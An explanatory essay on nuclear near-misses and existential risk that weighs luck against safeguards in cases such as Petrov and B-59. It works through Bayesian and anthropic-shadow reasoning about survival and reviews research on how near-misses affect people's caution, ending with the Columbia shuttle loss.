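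In *"On the Brink"—Really?*, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017) reviews the alleged nuclear crises and technical incidents since 1945 and rates them from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He denies that luck explains why nobody has used nuclear weapons since Nagasaki. He thinks the people in charge have, with rare exceptions, been responsible and careful. The historian Francis Gavin (2020) is nearly as sceptical. He writes in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

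Some of this disagreement comes from what each researcher counts. Baum and colleagues list weapons accidents alongside political crises, while Lewis and colleagues include only cases where someone might have decided to use a weapon. A leader's decision to reject a nuclear attack may show that restraint is strong, but a bomb falling out of a disintegrating plane tests only the engineering. Counting both together can make the record look more dangerous or more reassuring than it was. The political scientist Andrew Bennett adds that any list of close calls will remain biased and incomplete, because governments keep some data classified.

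Tertrais agrees with Lewis and colleagues that people behaved prudently when it mattered, but he takes this as evidence that nuclear weapons have been in good hands, while they take it as evidence that procedures kept failing and individuals had to make up for them. Which reading is right depends largely on what other people would have done in the same position. If 95 out of 100 Soviet officers would have acted as Petrov did, his caution was a reliable feature of the system. If only 20 would have, the world was lucky that he was on duty. Nobody has the data to settle this, and Petrov's own opinion of his colleagues is weak evidence.

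Rowan (2015), in *A Perfect Record*, calls the safety record impressive but writes that the risk of an incident "can never be completely eliminated", however much people refine the protocols. Tertrais could accept this and still hold that the past incidents were not close calls.

### What "luck" means

In ordinary speech, "lucky" can mean that a good outcome was improbable or just that nobody brought it about. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, Pelopidas (2020) gives what he presents as the first distinctive definition of nuclear luck, which political and military leaders had long acknowledged but scholars had not explained. In the 2019 interview, he calls an outcome lucky if it did not depend on anyone's control or if it came about because control failed. Examples would be an officer who prevents a launch by disobeying orders, or equipment that breaks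 down when a crew tries to carry out a launch order. He says the concept is neutral about religion, and that some believers call the same thing Providence.

This definition concerns only control, and a nuclear incident that nobody controlled was not necessarily likely to end in disaster. A driver who falls asleep for two seconds on an empty, straight road has no control over the car but will probably be fine. To claim that luck prevented a war, one also has to show that the war would have happened without it, which is much harder.

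| Case | What stopped it | What was left to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro | A switch set to "safe" | Whether the break-up caused a short circuit |
| B-59 | Arkhipov's refusal, or Savitsky's own restraint | Which submarine Arkhipov was aboard |
| NORAD | A check against radars and satellites | Very little |
| Petrov | One officer's judgement | Who was on duty |
| Norwegian rocket | Tracking the rocket until it was clearly harmless | Whether the warning reached the radar crews |

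Safeguards worked in the NORAD case. People made a serious mistake, and others caught it using a method designed for that purpose. Procedure also ended the alarm over the Norwegian rocket, although the system for passing on notifications had already failed. By chance, notice of the launch did not reach the radar crews, which helped cause the alarm.

A safety switch also worked at Goldsboro, and its designers deserve credit for it. But the switch was enough only because there was no short circuit as the aircraft broke up. That was luck, because nobody on the plane or the ground could influence which wires touched.

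Chance played the largest role in the other two cases. Arkhipov was chief of staff of a group of four submarines, each with a nuclear torpedo, and could have sailed in a different one. If Mozgovoi is right, the presence of one extra senior officer may have prevented a nuclear attack, but if Savranskaya is right, Savitsky would probably not have fired anyway. In either version, Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had no control over the submarine, because Kennedy didn't know about the torpedo and Khrushchev couldn't reach the crew. So both governments were lucky in Pelopidas's sense, even if Savranskaya is right that the outcome was never in much doubt.

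Petrov was on duty by chance and at least partly departed from procedure, so his decision was lucky by the same definition. But his superiors could have stopped a war, and no one knows whether they would have. The evidence supports the claim that luck kept a dangerous report from going up the chain of command, but it is too weak to support Weiner's claim that luck prevented a war.

Several participants in the Cuban missile crisis credited luck for its outcome. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state whom Kennedy consulted, put it down to "plain dumb luck", and McNamara later said that "we lucked out". Pelopidas complains that scholars quote such remarks but still describe the crisis as skilful management of risk, a habit he links to overconfidence. The men's testimony deserves some weight because they had good reason to claim the credit themselves, though participants can be wrong and they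 knew little of what was happening on the other side.

A defender of nuclear deterrence can answer with a remark by the economist Thomas Schelling, which Pelopidas quotes to criticize it: "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." In all four cases that involved people's judgement, someone would have had to decide to use a nuclear weapon. But an accident can cause that decision if it produces a false report and the person acting on it has eight minutes to think.

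Schelling's own theory also gives chance a larger role than this remark implies. A threat to start a nuclear war against a country that can destroy you in return is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A crisis may escalate into war even if neither side wants one, and fear of this makes both sides careful. Weiner concludes that anyone who relies on deterrence relies partly on luck. If she is right, better procedures can make near-misses rarer but can't eliminate them while governments use the fear of losing control as a threat.

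### Whether accidental war has become less likely

Even if luck mattered in 1962 or 1983, the risk of accidental nuclear war may have fallen since. Wildeford (2022), in *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, identifies ten incidents that had some real chance of leading to an accidental nuclear exchange. They were most common in the 1960s, and he finds none after 1995. He gives several reasons to expect the trend to last. Most of the incidents involved computers or sensors that mistook something harmless for an attack, and the technology has improved. The Cold War ended, and arms control helped to cut the world's stockpile from over 63,000 warheads in the 1980s to under 14,000. He warns that tensions with Russia and China may be reversing some of these gains, and he puts the chance of an accidental exchange between 2022 and 2032 at about 2%.

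The stockpile has continued to shrink. Responsible Statecraft (2025) reports 12,331 warheads, about 9,600 of them active, spread among nine countries. Having fewer weapons means fewer chances to drop one. In 1968, after another crash, the United States stopped keeping bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board, which has done even more to reduce the risk of accidents like Goldsboro. Further cuts would make a war started by a false alarm less destructive, but they wouldn't make the false alarm much less likely, because a country with 500 missiles ready to fire can misread a research rocket as easily as one with 5,000.

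The lack of known incidents since 1995 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A reader replying to Wildeford pointed out that the usual 25-year wait for secret documents is an American rule, and that other countries release less. Even under that rule, historians writing in 2022 could not expect many records from after 1997, so the years without known incidents were almost exactly the years with closed files. The same reader noticed that six of the ten incidents were American, three were Soviet or Russian, and one involved both countries. None came from the other seven nuclear states. Those states have fewer weapons and ought to have fewer accidents, but it is suspicious that they have no recorded incidents at all. Lewis and colleagues similarly warn that the lack of known incidents in China and North Korea may only reflect secrecy.

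But secrecy can't explain the whole gap. The 1979 alarm and the Norwegian rocket both reached the newspapers quickly, and a false alarm that sent planes into the air would be hard to hide today. The lack of reports is therefore some evidence that such alarms haven't happened recently, especially in the United States. It is much weaker evidence against incidents like B-59, whose most alarming details took about forty years to come out.

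Whether the record looks quiet also depends on which incidents people count. Lewis and colleagues describe an American bomber that flew between two bases in 2007 with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles, apparently without the crew knowing, and a collision between British and French nuclear-armed submarines in 2009. Baum and colleagues include the false missile warning that officials in Hawaii sent to people's phones in 2018. None of these came near to starting a war, so Wildeford has good reason to leave them out, but they suggest that people still make basic mistakes with nuclear weapons.

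Another reader disputed the trend itself. China has been moving towards launch on warning, a policy of firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. If the United States and Russia each run some risk of reacting to a false alarm, a third country with the same policy could raise the total risk by half, and perhaps more while its warning system is new. This is a rough guess that assumes all three systems are equally prone to error. The reader also argued that warning systems have grown into large networks with more places to fail, so better sensors don't necessarily reduce false alarms overall. China might mistake a conventional American attack for a strike on its nuclear missiles, and better sensors would help little because the incoming weapons would be real.

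Better equipment has not given people more time to decide. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* objects that a decision to launch has to be made within minutes, based on radar, satellites and human messages that can all be wrong. The military copes by rehearsing scripted procedures, which in the organization's view biases the process towards launching. Petrov's hesitation was valuable because he departed from such a script. A third reader of Wildeford's post asked what would happen if AI systems replaced people in these decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but a person who has eight minutes to decide and relies on software's conclusions may not have much control.

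Wildeford is probably right that an accident is less likely to start a nuclear war now than in the 1960s, when bombers flew with nuclear weapons on board and early-warning systems were new. The case that this risk will keep falling is weaker because it relies partly on arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, which ran to February 2026.

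## What can be inferred from having survived so far

No country has attacked another with nuclear weapons since August 1945. If nuclear war had been very likely in each of those 81 years, one would almost certainly have happened by now, so the highest estimates of the risk must be wrong. But the record rules out fewer estimates than people tend to assume.

### What 81 years without a nuclear war exclude

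Let *r* be the annual risk, meaning the probability that a nuclear war starts in a given year if none has started before. If *r* stays constant, the chance of getting through *n* years without a war is

P(no war in *n* years) = (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If the risk of war were 10% a year, the chance of 81 years without one would be about one in 5,000. At 3.6% a year, it would be about 5%. Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis if the observed outcome would have less than a 5% chance under it, so by that convention the record rules out only a constant risk above about 3.6%. A constant risk of 3% is still consistent with the record and would make a war more likely than not within the next 25 years.

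Baum and colleagues (2018) advise against estimating the annual risk of nuclear war from the one that happened, in 1945. They calculated that one nuclear war in 72 years gives a rate of about 1.4% a year, but at the time only one country had the bomb and it had no nuclear retaliation to fear. The risk also changes with politics, and some experts think it rose during the Ukraine crisis of 2013 to 2015.

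Quiet periods are also hard to interpret for conventional wars. The small number of large wars since 1945 doesn't yet prove that war is dying out, though many people think it does. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) compares the record with a model in which the rate of new wars never changes. Most of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one since 1945. The world may really have become more peaceful, but if the rate has not changed, the model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

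The 5% convention leaves some levels of risk open without showing how probable each one is. Bayes's theorem gives those probabilities if we state a starting probability for each level. We multiply each starting probability by how probable the observed events would be at that level of risk, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. For illustration, suppose the annual risk is either 0.1% or 2%, we initially think the two equally probable, and the record of near-misses is three times as likely if the risk is 2%.

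| | Annual risk of 0.1% | Annual risk of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of 81 years without a war | 92% | 19% |
| Belief after 81 years without a war | 83% | 17% |
| Belief after adding the near-misses | 61% | 39% |

The years without war are strong evidence against the higher risk, but the near-misses reverse more than half of that effect. The result also depends on the starting belief. Someone who initially gave the higher risk only a 10% probability would end at about 7%.

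Even a modest belief in the higher risk raises the forecast a lot, because the higher risk is twenty times the lower one. Averaged over both possibilities, next year's risk is 0.43% without the near-misses and 0.84% with them.

### Why near-misses cut both ways

A near-miss is evidence both that something dangerous happened and that something stopped it. Suppose there have been twenty incidents. If each had a 10% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of surviving all twenty was 12%, and if each had a 1% chance, it was 82%. Someone who initially thought these two risk levels equally likely should now put about 13% on the higher one. A long list of incidents that all ended safely is therefore a reason to think that each one was fairly safe.

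But a longer list also means that people run the risk more often, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Twenty safe endings exclude, at 95% confidence, a chance of disaster above about 14% per incident. With one incident every four years, that comes to roughly 3.4% a year. Forty safe endings would lower the limit to about 7% per incident, but the incidents would come twice as often, so the annual limit would hardly change. Both annual limits are close to the 3.6% that comes from counting years and ignoring incidents. To learn more, historians have to find out what kept each incident from becoming a disaster.

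If a safeguard kept a past incident from becoming a nuclear war, as in the NORAD false alarm of 1979, the same safeguard will probably work again. If chance did, as it may have when Stanislav Petrov was on duty in 1983, the next incident could end differently. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) points out that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed protocol, and that some analysts think this might have started a war.

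An average over all incidents can also be misleading. Suppose nineteen of the twenty had a 0.1% chance of disaster and one had a 30% chance. The chance of surviving them all would be 69%, and nearly all the danger would come from that one incident. We may therefore learn more about the risk by finding out what happened aboard the submarine B-59 than by adding a dozen minor alarms to the list.

Another approach is to break the path to war into steps and use history for the steps that have happened. Baum and colleagues describe a model of this kind by Martin Hellman, for a war that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba. He multiplies four numbers:

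- the rate of events that could start such a crisis, 0.06 a year
- the chance that one of them does, about one in three
- the chance that the crisis leads someone to use a nuclear weapon, between 10% and 50%
- the chance that this becomes a full-scale nuclear war, also between 10% and 50%

Hellman's estimate is between about 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Only the first two numbers behind it come from the historical record, which gave him just three starting events to count. Baum and colleagues object that with slightly different luck there could have been one such event, or five, so he should have used ranges even for these two numbers. The last two steps have never happened in a crisis of this kind, so Hellman had to use his judgement for those numbers, and they account for all of the 25-fold spread in his result.

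### Why a long future needs falling risk

Past luck does not reduce the next year's risk, although someone who accepts that luck helped in the past may still hope it will continue. A man who survives several rounds of Russian roulette has not removed any bullets from the revolver, but he has some reason to think it holds few.

If the annual risk of a catastrophe that nobody can recover from stays at 1%, the chance of avoiding it is 90% over a decade, 37% over a century and less than 1% over five centuries. A smaller constant risk only delays this decline. At 0.1% a year, the chance takes a thousand years to fall to 37%.

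The danger is hard to notice from one year to the next. A president who takes a 1% risk of catastrophe each year for a four-year term has a 96% chance of leaving office without one, and can then claim that the policy worked. If twenty-five presidents in a row do the same, the chance of getting through all 100 years without a catastrophe is only 37%.

The risk does not have to be constant for this argument to work. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, give a formula for risks that change over time. When each annual risk is small, it amounts to

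P(survival) ≈ e^(−*R*),

where *R* is the sum of all the annual risks. People can survive indefinitely only if this sum stays finite, which means that the risk has to fall towards zero, and quickly enough.

If the annual risk starts at 1% and falls by 2% of itself each year, the risks never add up to more than 0.5, and the chance of surviving forever is about 61%. Nearly two-thirds of the danger comes in the first fifty years, so early efforts to reduce it are worth the most. If the risk fell by 4% of itself each year, the chance of surviving forever would rise to 78%. Starting at 0.5% and keeping the 2% decline would also raise it to 78%.

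If the decline in risk slows too much, the chance of long-term survival still shrinks towards zero. Suppose the risk starts at 1% a year and drops to a half of that after 50 years, a third after 100, a quarter after 150, and so on. At first it falls almost as fast as in the 61% case, but after 5,000 years the chance of having survived is only about 10% and still falling. A small constant risk has the same effect. This is why arguments for a very long future usually include some version of the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk will fall to a very low level if people get through the present danger.

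One objection is that nobody knows the annual risk, and that this uncertainty makes the long-run outlook better than it seems. Suppose the beliefs at the bottom of the table above applied to an unrecoverable catastrophe, with a 61% chance that the annual risk is 0.1% and a 39% chance that it is 2%. The average is 0.84%, and a constant risk of 0.84% would leave a 1.5% chance of surviving 500 years. With the uncertainty included, the chance is about 37%. The objection is therefore correct, but almost all of that 37% comes from the possibility that the risk is already low. If the risk is 2%, there is practically no chance of lasting 500 years by luck.

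### The anthropic shadow

Another objection is that survival can't be used as evidence at all. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be left to observe it, so people will always find that they have survived, whether the danger was large or small.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, turn this into a simple model. Let P be the probability of a catastrophe in some past period, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, and let Q be the probability that humanity survives it. They take P as 50% and Q as 10%. Imagine a thousand planets like Earth. Five hundred have no eruption, and of the other five hundred, only fifty still have people on them. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and only 9% of them have an eruption in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. In general, the share of inhabited planets with a past eruption is

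PQ / (1 − P + PQ),

which falls further below P as eruptions become deadlier. If Q is zero, no inhabited planet has had an eruption, however common eruptions are. For events certain to kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call the part of history that nobody could have observed the anthropic shadow. They think it biases estimates that rely mainly on traces left on Earth, such as those for asteroids, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. If an object 100 kilometres across had hit the Earth in the last million years, nobody would be alive to find the crater. The bias is smaller where scientists have evidence from beyond Earth. For example, astronomers can estimate the danger from passing stars or black holes by studying the rest of the galaxy, where what they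 see does not depend on Earth having escaped disaster.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, apply the same idea to events that would sterilize whole regions of space. They argue that Earth's survival for four billion years does not rule out such events every 10,000 years, because observers only live in places that have been spared. They instead estimate the rate from when Earth formed, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. If these events were common, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. Because Earth formed late, they conclude that a habitable planet suffers such an event at most about once in a billion years.

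### Thomas's reply

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the anthropic shadow creates no bias. He accepts the model's arithmetic but thinks its defenders notice that survivors tend to have seen few catastrophes and forget that surviving for a long time is itself strong evidence of low risk.

To illustrate his argument, suppose people have lived through eleven periods, with an eruption in exactly one, and know that anyone has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. They want to know whether the probability of an eruption in each period is one in eleven, the frequency they observe, or one in two.

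| | Probability of one in two | Probability of one in eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, among survivors | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of both together | 0.05% | 3.9% |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a single eruption is about four times as likely if eruptions are common, so that row alone suggests that the observed frequency understates the true one. But the first row favours the lower probability, one in eleven, by about 280 to 1. Together, the two rows favour it by about 72 to 1, so the observed frequency was a good guide.

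The effects cancel because the chance of surviving a known number of eruptions does not depend on how likely those eruptions were. If there was exactly one eruption, the chance of surviving it was 10%, whether eruptions are common or rare. That 10% multiplies both sides of the comparison and drops out. With *k* eruptions, the factor is Qᵏ, which also drops out.

Thomas gives a more everyday version, in which a dog sometimes barks when a coin lands heads. Someone who has counted the heads over many flips learns nothing more about the coin's bias from the dog's silence. A post called *against anthropic shadow* reaches the same conclusion using a planet where the sky is more likely to be blue if the risk of catastrophe is small. If the inhabitants correct their records for the fact that their sky is blue, they also have to count the blue sky as evidence of safety, and the two adjustments cancel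 out.

A defender of the shadow could reply that the dog's owner would have been there whether or not the dog barked, whereas an extinct civilization leaves no one to study its history. So Thomas imagines a Martian, Jill, who faces no danger and studies Earth from a distance. She could have found it lifeless, but she finds it inhabited, with a certain number of past eruptions, and uses that number to estimate the risk in the ordinary way. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything about its history that she knows. They differ only in who they are, which has no bearing on the risk of eruptions, so if Jill's estimate is sound, Jack can adopt it.

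The intuition behind the shadow often comes from an analogy with a fishing net. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only longer fish learns nothing about the small ones. In Thomas's version, she also knows that the makers designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, so she can infer from the size of the holes that there are no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so what she can infer depends on everything she knows, not on whether her catch could have been different.

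The most debatable part of Thomas's argument concerns the number of observers. A fatal eruption reduces the number of people who will ever live. Some philosophers think that a person who did not know who he was, and then found out, should shift his belief towards worlds with fewer people, because he had a better chance of being that particular person in a small world. This would make early extinction look more likely, as in the doomsday argument. Thomas prefers to match beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, and not to let the odds of a coin flip depend on how many people it might affect, though he admits that this is open to dispute. Even if he is wrong, the correction would apply to Jill as much as to Jack, so it would be a doomsday argument and not an effect of Jack's inability to observe his own extinction.

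Thomas is convincing on the main point, that a person should reason from all the available evidence, including long survival. His direct method, which uses the fact of survival itself, gives a tighter limit than Tegmark and Bostrom's indirect one for the events they studied. At 95% confidence, they found that such events happen on average at most once every 2.5 billion years. Thomas gets once every 4.5 billion years.

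### Why the shadow matters less for nuclear war

Even someone who rejects Thomas's reply should expect the anthropic shadow to have little effect on estimates of the risk of nuclear war. A comment in *nuclear war anthropics* points out that many outcomes lie between no war and the death of everyone. A war could destroy the United States, the Soviet Union and several other countries and still leave people alive elsewhere, who would certainly know that it had happened.

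In the model of Ćirković and colleagues, the size of the supposed bias depends on the chance of surviving a catastrophe. With a 50% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of surviving it, the true probability is 5.5 times the observed frequency. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving a nuclear war, the factor would be 1.06, too small to matter beside the other uncertainties. Baum and colleagues list this bias among their reasons for thinking that the risk of nuclear war is higher than the historical frequency suggests. It is the weakest item on their list, and their point about near-misses does not depend on it, since people remember near-misses whether or not a war would have killed everyone.

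### Old dangers and new ones

Survival is much better evidence about natural dangers than about technological ones, because people have faced natural dangers for so long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the age of the human species to put an upper bound on the combined risk of extinction from all natural causes, including any that scientists have not discovered. If the risk is a constant *μ* per year, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−*μt*). They set *t* to 200,000 years, a conservative estimate of the age of modern humans, and rule out values of *μ* that would make surviving that long too unlikely.

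| Record of survival | Limit on annual risk | Chance of so long a record at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | One in a million |
| Modern humans, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | One in ten |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | One in ten |

These are upper limits, so the real risk could be far lower. The middle row implies that the chance of natural extinction in the next century is at most about one in 870.

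Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test several versions of a possible observation bias. If a species needs a long time to develop science, anyone able to study the question is bound to find a long past. If science depends on a single lucky step that could come at any time, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, even if that step usually takes billions of years, because a species that produced scientists despite a high risk would have had to do so quickly, and those scientists would find a short past. The limits fail only if early science is almost impossible, for example if it always takes close to 200,000 years. The researchers find this implausible, partly because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such things became widespread. Thomas thinks none of these cases requires a correction, so the limits hold up whether Thomas or Snyder-Beattie's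 team is right.

Other evidence also suggests that the natural risk of extinction is low. Estimates from fossils put a mammal species' chance of extinction at no more than about two in a million per year. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years. The hardest case to reconcile with a low risk is the eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago. Ćirković and colleagues called it perhaps the one existential catastrophe that almost happened, because it may have left only about a thousand people alive. Later evidence makes this doubtful. Sediment from Lake Malawi shows no severe volcanic winter in East Africa, communities in South Africa did well before and after the eruption, and most other great apes show no collapse in numbers at the time.

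The limits cover only dangers that have not grown. Air travel, for example, could spread a natural disease that would once have died out in one valley. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that their result is still useful in such cases. Anyone who claims that a natural disease now has more than a one in 1,000 chance per year of ending humanity would have to argue that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous, and perhaps 870 times.

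The same method is almost useless for nuclear weapons. Under the one-in-ten standard in the table, a record of 81 years limits the annual risk to about 2.8%, which is more than 2,000 times weaker than the natural limit under that standard. A technology invented last year has almost no record. A long run of safe inventions doesn't solve the problem either, since the next one may work differently from all the earlier ones.

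Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made extinction risks are much larger than natural ones. They illustrate this with Kennedy's estimate that the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis was at least one in three. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was about one in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. But this compares the worst year of the nuclear age with a long-run average. Spread over 81 years, the risk from the crisis averages only one in 243,000 a year, which is within the limits based on 200,000 years of survival. To show that nuclear weapons are the greater danger, one has to add the risk from other crises and accidents, or give reasons to think that a nuclear war would have more than a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone.

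Their conclusion is probably still right when newer technologies are included, but the record is too short to support it, so the argument has to come from how those technologies work. Anyone who thinks that engineered viruses or artificial general intelligence pose little risk of extinction also needs such an argument, like the one physicists had for thinking that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

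## How people and institutions respond to near-misses

Someone who survives a close call may look for what went wrong, or may just feel safer. Feeling a little safer can be reasonable, because harmless outcomes are evidence of low risk. Suppose a homeowner has no idea how often hurricanes damage houses like hers, and treats every rate from zero to 100% as equally likely. After three harmless storms, Bayes's theorem lowers her estimate for the next one from 50% to 20%. But if she has records of 100 storms, 20 of which damaged such houses, three more harmless ones lower her estimate only from 20% to about 19%. People make a mistake if a lucky escape reassures them much more than the evidence justifies, or if it stops them from fixing the fault that nearly hurt them.

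### Judging the outcome

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people treat near-misses as successes. Students, NASA employees and contractors read about a man managing an unmanned spacecraft. He was short of time, so he skipped a peer review and did not investigate a possible design flaw. His decisions were the same in every version of the story, but there were three endings. In the first, the mission went smoothly. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, and the spacecraft kept working only because of where the sun happened to be. In the third, the sun was in the wrong place and the mission failed.

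Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission went smoothly, and gave the one whose mission failed significantly different ratings. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, so participants were mostly judging him on luck, in this case the position of the sun. An organization that judges managers this way will promote those who cut corners and are lucky.

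In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through weather that could wreck it. Everyone saw data on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near-misses. That group was more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near-misses had mainly made the danger feel smaller, rather than leading participants to sensibly revise the odds. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) made a similar argument about storms.

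A near-miss can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied householders facing a hurricane, holidaymakers booking Caribbean cruises and managers of an oil rig in a storm's path. They found that whether an escape leads to complacency or action depends on how people interpret it. A homeowner whose house comes through a storm untouched may conclude that the house is strong. If she notices that a tree came down a few feet from her bed, she is more likely to conclude that she was nearly killed. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first a "resilient" near-miss and the second a "vulnerable" one. People who remember a resilient near-miss take fewer precautions against the next hazard, and a reminder of the harm that nearly happened counteracts this.

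Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, examined why near-misses can make people less cautious. Some participants were told about an earlier hurricane that had done no harm, some about one with obvious bad effects, and some about neither. Those told about the harmless hurricane were the least likely to protect themselves. They were no more willing to take risks in general than the other participants, but they felt more optimistic, which explained at least part of the difference in their decisions.

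These storms were imaginary, and participants had nothing to lose. The evidence from real storms is less clear. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that summer, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions to leave or stay. But these people had experienced a false alarm. Someone who stays at home and escapes unharmed may draw the more dangerous conclusion that staying is safe.

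The two interpretations also appear in the dispute over nuclear near-misses. Bruno Tertrais credits careful people for the safe outcomes, while Patricia Lewis and her colleagues credit luck. The experiments suggest that readers of Tertrais will want fewer precautions, but they can't show which account is right, because an account that makes people more careful can still exaggerate the danger.

### Whether people are too optimistic in general

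Lucky escapes may also reinforce people's existing optimism about their own futures. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*, Neil Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. As a group, they were too optimistic, because the average student's chances can't be better than the group's average.

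Weinstein suspected that students thought of their own advantages and forgot that their classmates had similar ones. He asked one group to list what affected their chances, then showed the lists to another group. The second group's optimism shrank but did not disappear.

Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn (2011) argued in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events: A Cautionary Note* that people who judge their risk accurately could produce much the same results. Suppose 10 people in a group of 100 will get a disease, and everyone in the group knows who they are. The average risk is 10%, so the ten future patients are 90 percentage points above average and the others are 10 points below, and the differences cancel out. But researchers usually ask for answers on a short scale, such as −3 to +3. If the patients answer +3 and everyone else answers −1, the group's average is −0.6. The group looks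 optimistic even though everyone is right, because the scale can't show how far above average the patients' risk is.

Small samples add to the problem. If a disease strikes one person in twenty, a random sample of twenty has a 36% chance of including no future patients. Everyone in such a sample could correctly say that they are at below-average risk.

Another line of research looks at how people respond to news. Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan (2011) asked participants in *How Unrealistic Optimism Is Maintained in the Face of Reality* to estimate their chances of suffering misfortunes, showed them the average rates and then asked them to estimate again. Participants changed their estimates more when the news was good. Punit Shah and colleagues (2016) replied in *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating* that the method can find this pattern even in simulated people who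 have no bias. Sharot's group defended the effect with further tests. But Jason Burton and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism Where There Is None*, found the same asymmetry for neutral events, where neither a higher nor a lower rate is good news. This is a serious problem for the original interpretation, and the question remains disputed.

The evidence is better when researchers can check each prediction against what happened. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Even when asked to assume that everything went as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days.

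People are too optimistic about some things, but a universal optimism bias is much less certain than popular accounts suggest. Weinstein's finding would also have little bearing on human extinction even if it were sound, because his students expected to do better than other people, which is impossible in a catastrophe that kills everyone.

### Overconfidence about nuclear crises

Officials in a nuclear crisis have even less chance to check their predictions than students do. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* contrasts them with weather forecasters, who predict rain well because they do it often and soon find out whether they were right. The same forecasters do worse on hurricanes, which are rarer, and nuclear crises are rarer still. The article also describes war games in which the more overconfident players were more likely to attack.

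Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, traces the widespread confidence that leaders can manage nuclear crises to failures to learn from past ones. One problem is that supporters of deterrence often assume that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders and that frightened leaders are careful. If the weapons don't automatically cause fear, a leader who has never felt it may take risks that an earlier leader would have avoided. Pelopidas worries that once the last senior officials who lived through the Cuban missile crisis have died, their successors will know it only from books.

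People also fill gaps in the record with theory. Chatham House recounts that Kennedy's military advisers kept pressing him to invade Cuba. Robert McNamara learned only in 1992 that Soviet forces on the island had already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. Anyone who studied the crisis before then could have judged the advice much safer than it was. Because of such gaps, Pelopidas went through unpublished French documents, and he finds that some of the sources of overconfidence are especially acute in France.

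People often mistake luck for skill after a near-miss, so a future leader may rely on skill that nobody had. Pelopidas wants researchers to study luck directly.

Power may make this worse. According to Chatham House, people who feel powerful, or who just remember feeling powerful, trust their intuition more. That is worrying when someone has only minutes to decide whether an attack is real.

### Columbia

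NASA had the opportunity to learn from near-misses before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, because shuttles had repeatedly returned with evidence of them. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam weighing less than two pounds broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned through the atmosphere. The shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

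The space shuttle's designers had required that its fuel tank shed no debris that could harm the shuttle. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off the tank on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Foam had damaged the heat-resistant tiles so often that engineers came to treat repairs as routine maintenance. In October 2002, a large piece hit a booster rocket on another shuttle. It came from the same part of the tank as the foam that later struck Columbia. Managers allowed two more launches, the second of them Columbia's, before anyone had finished investigating.

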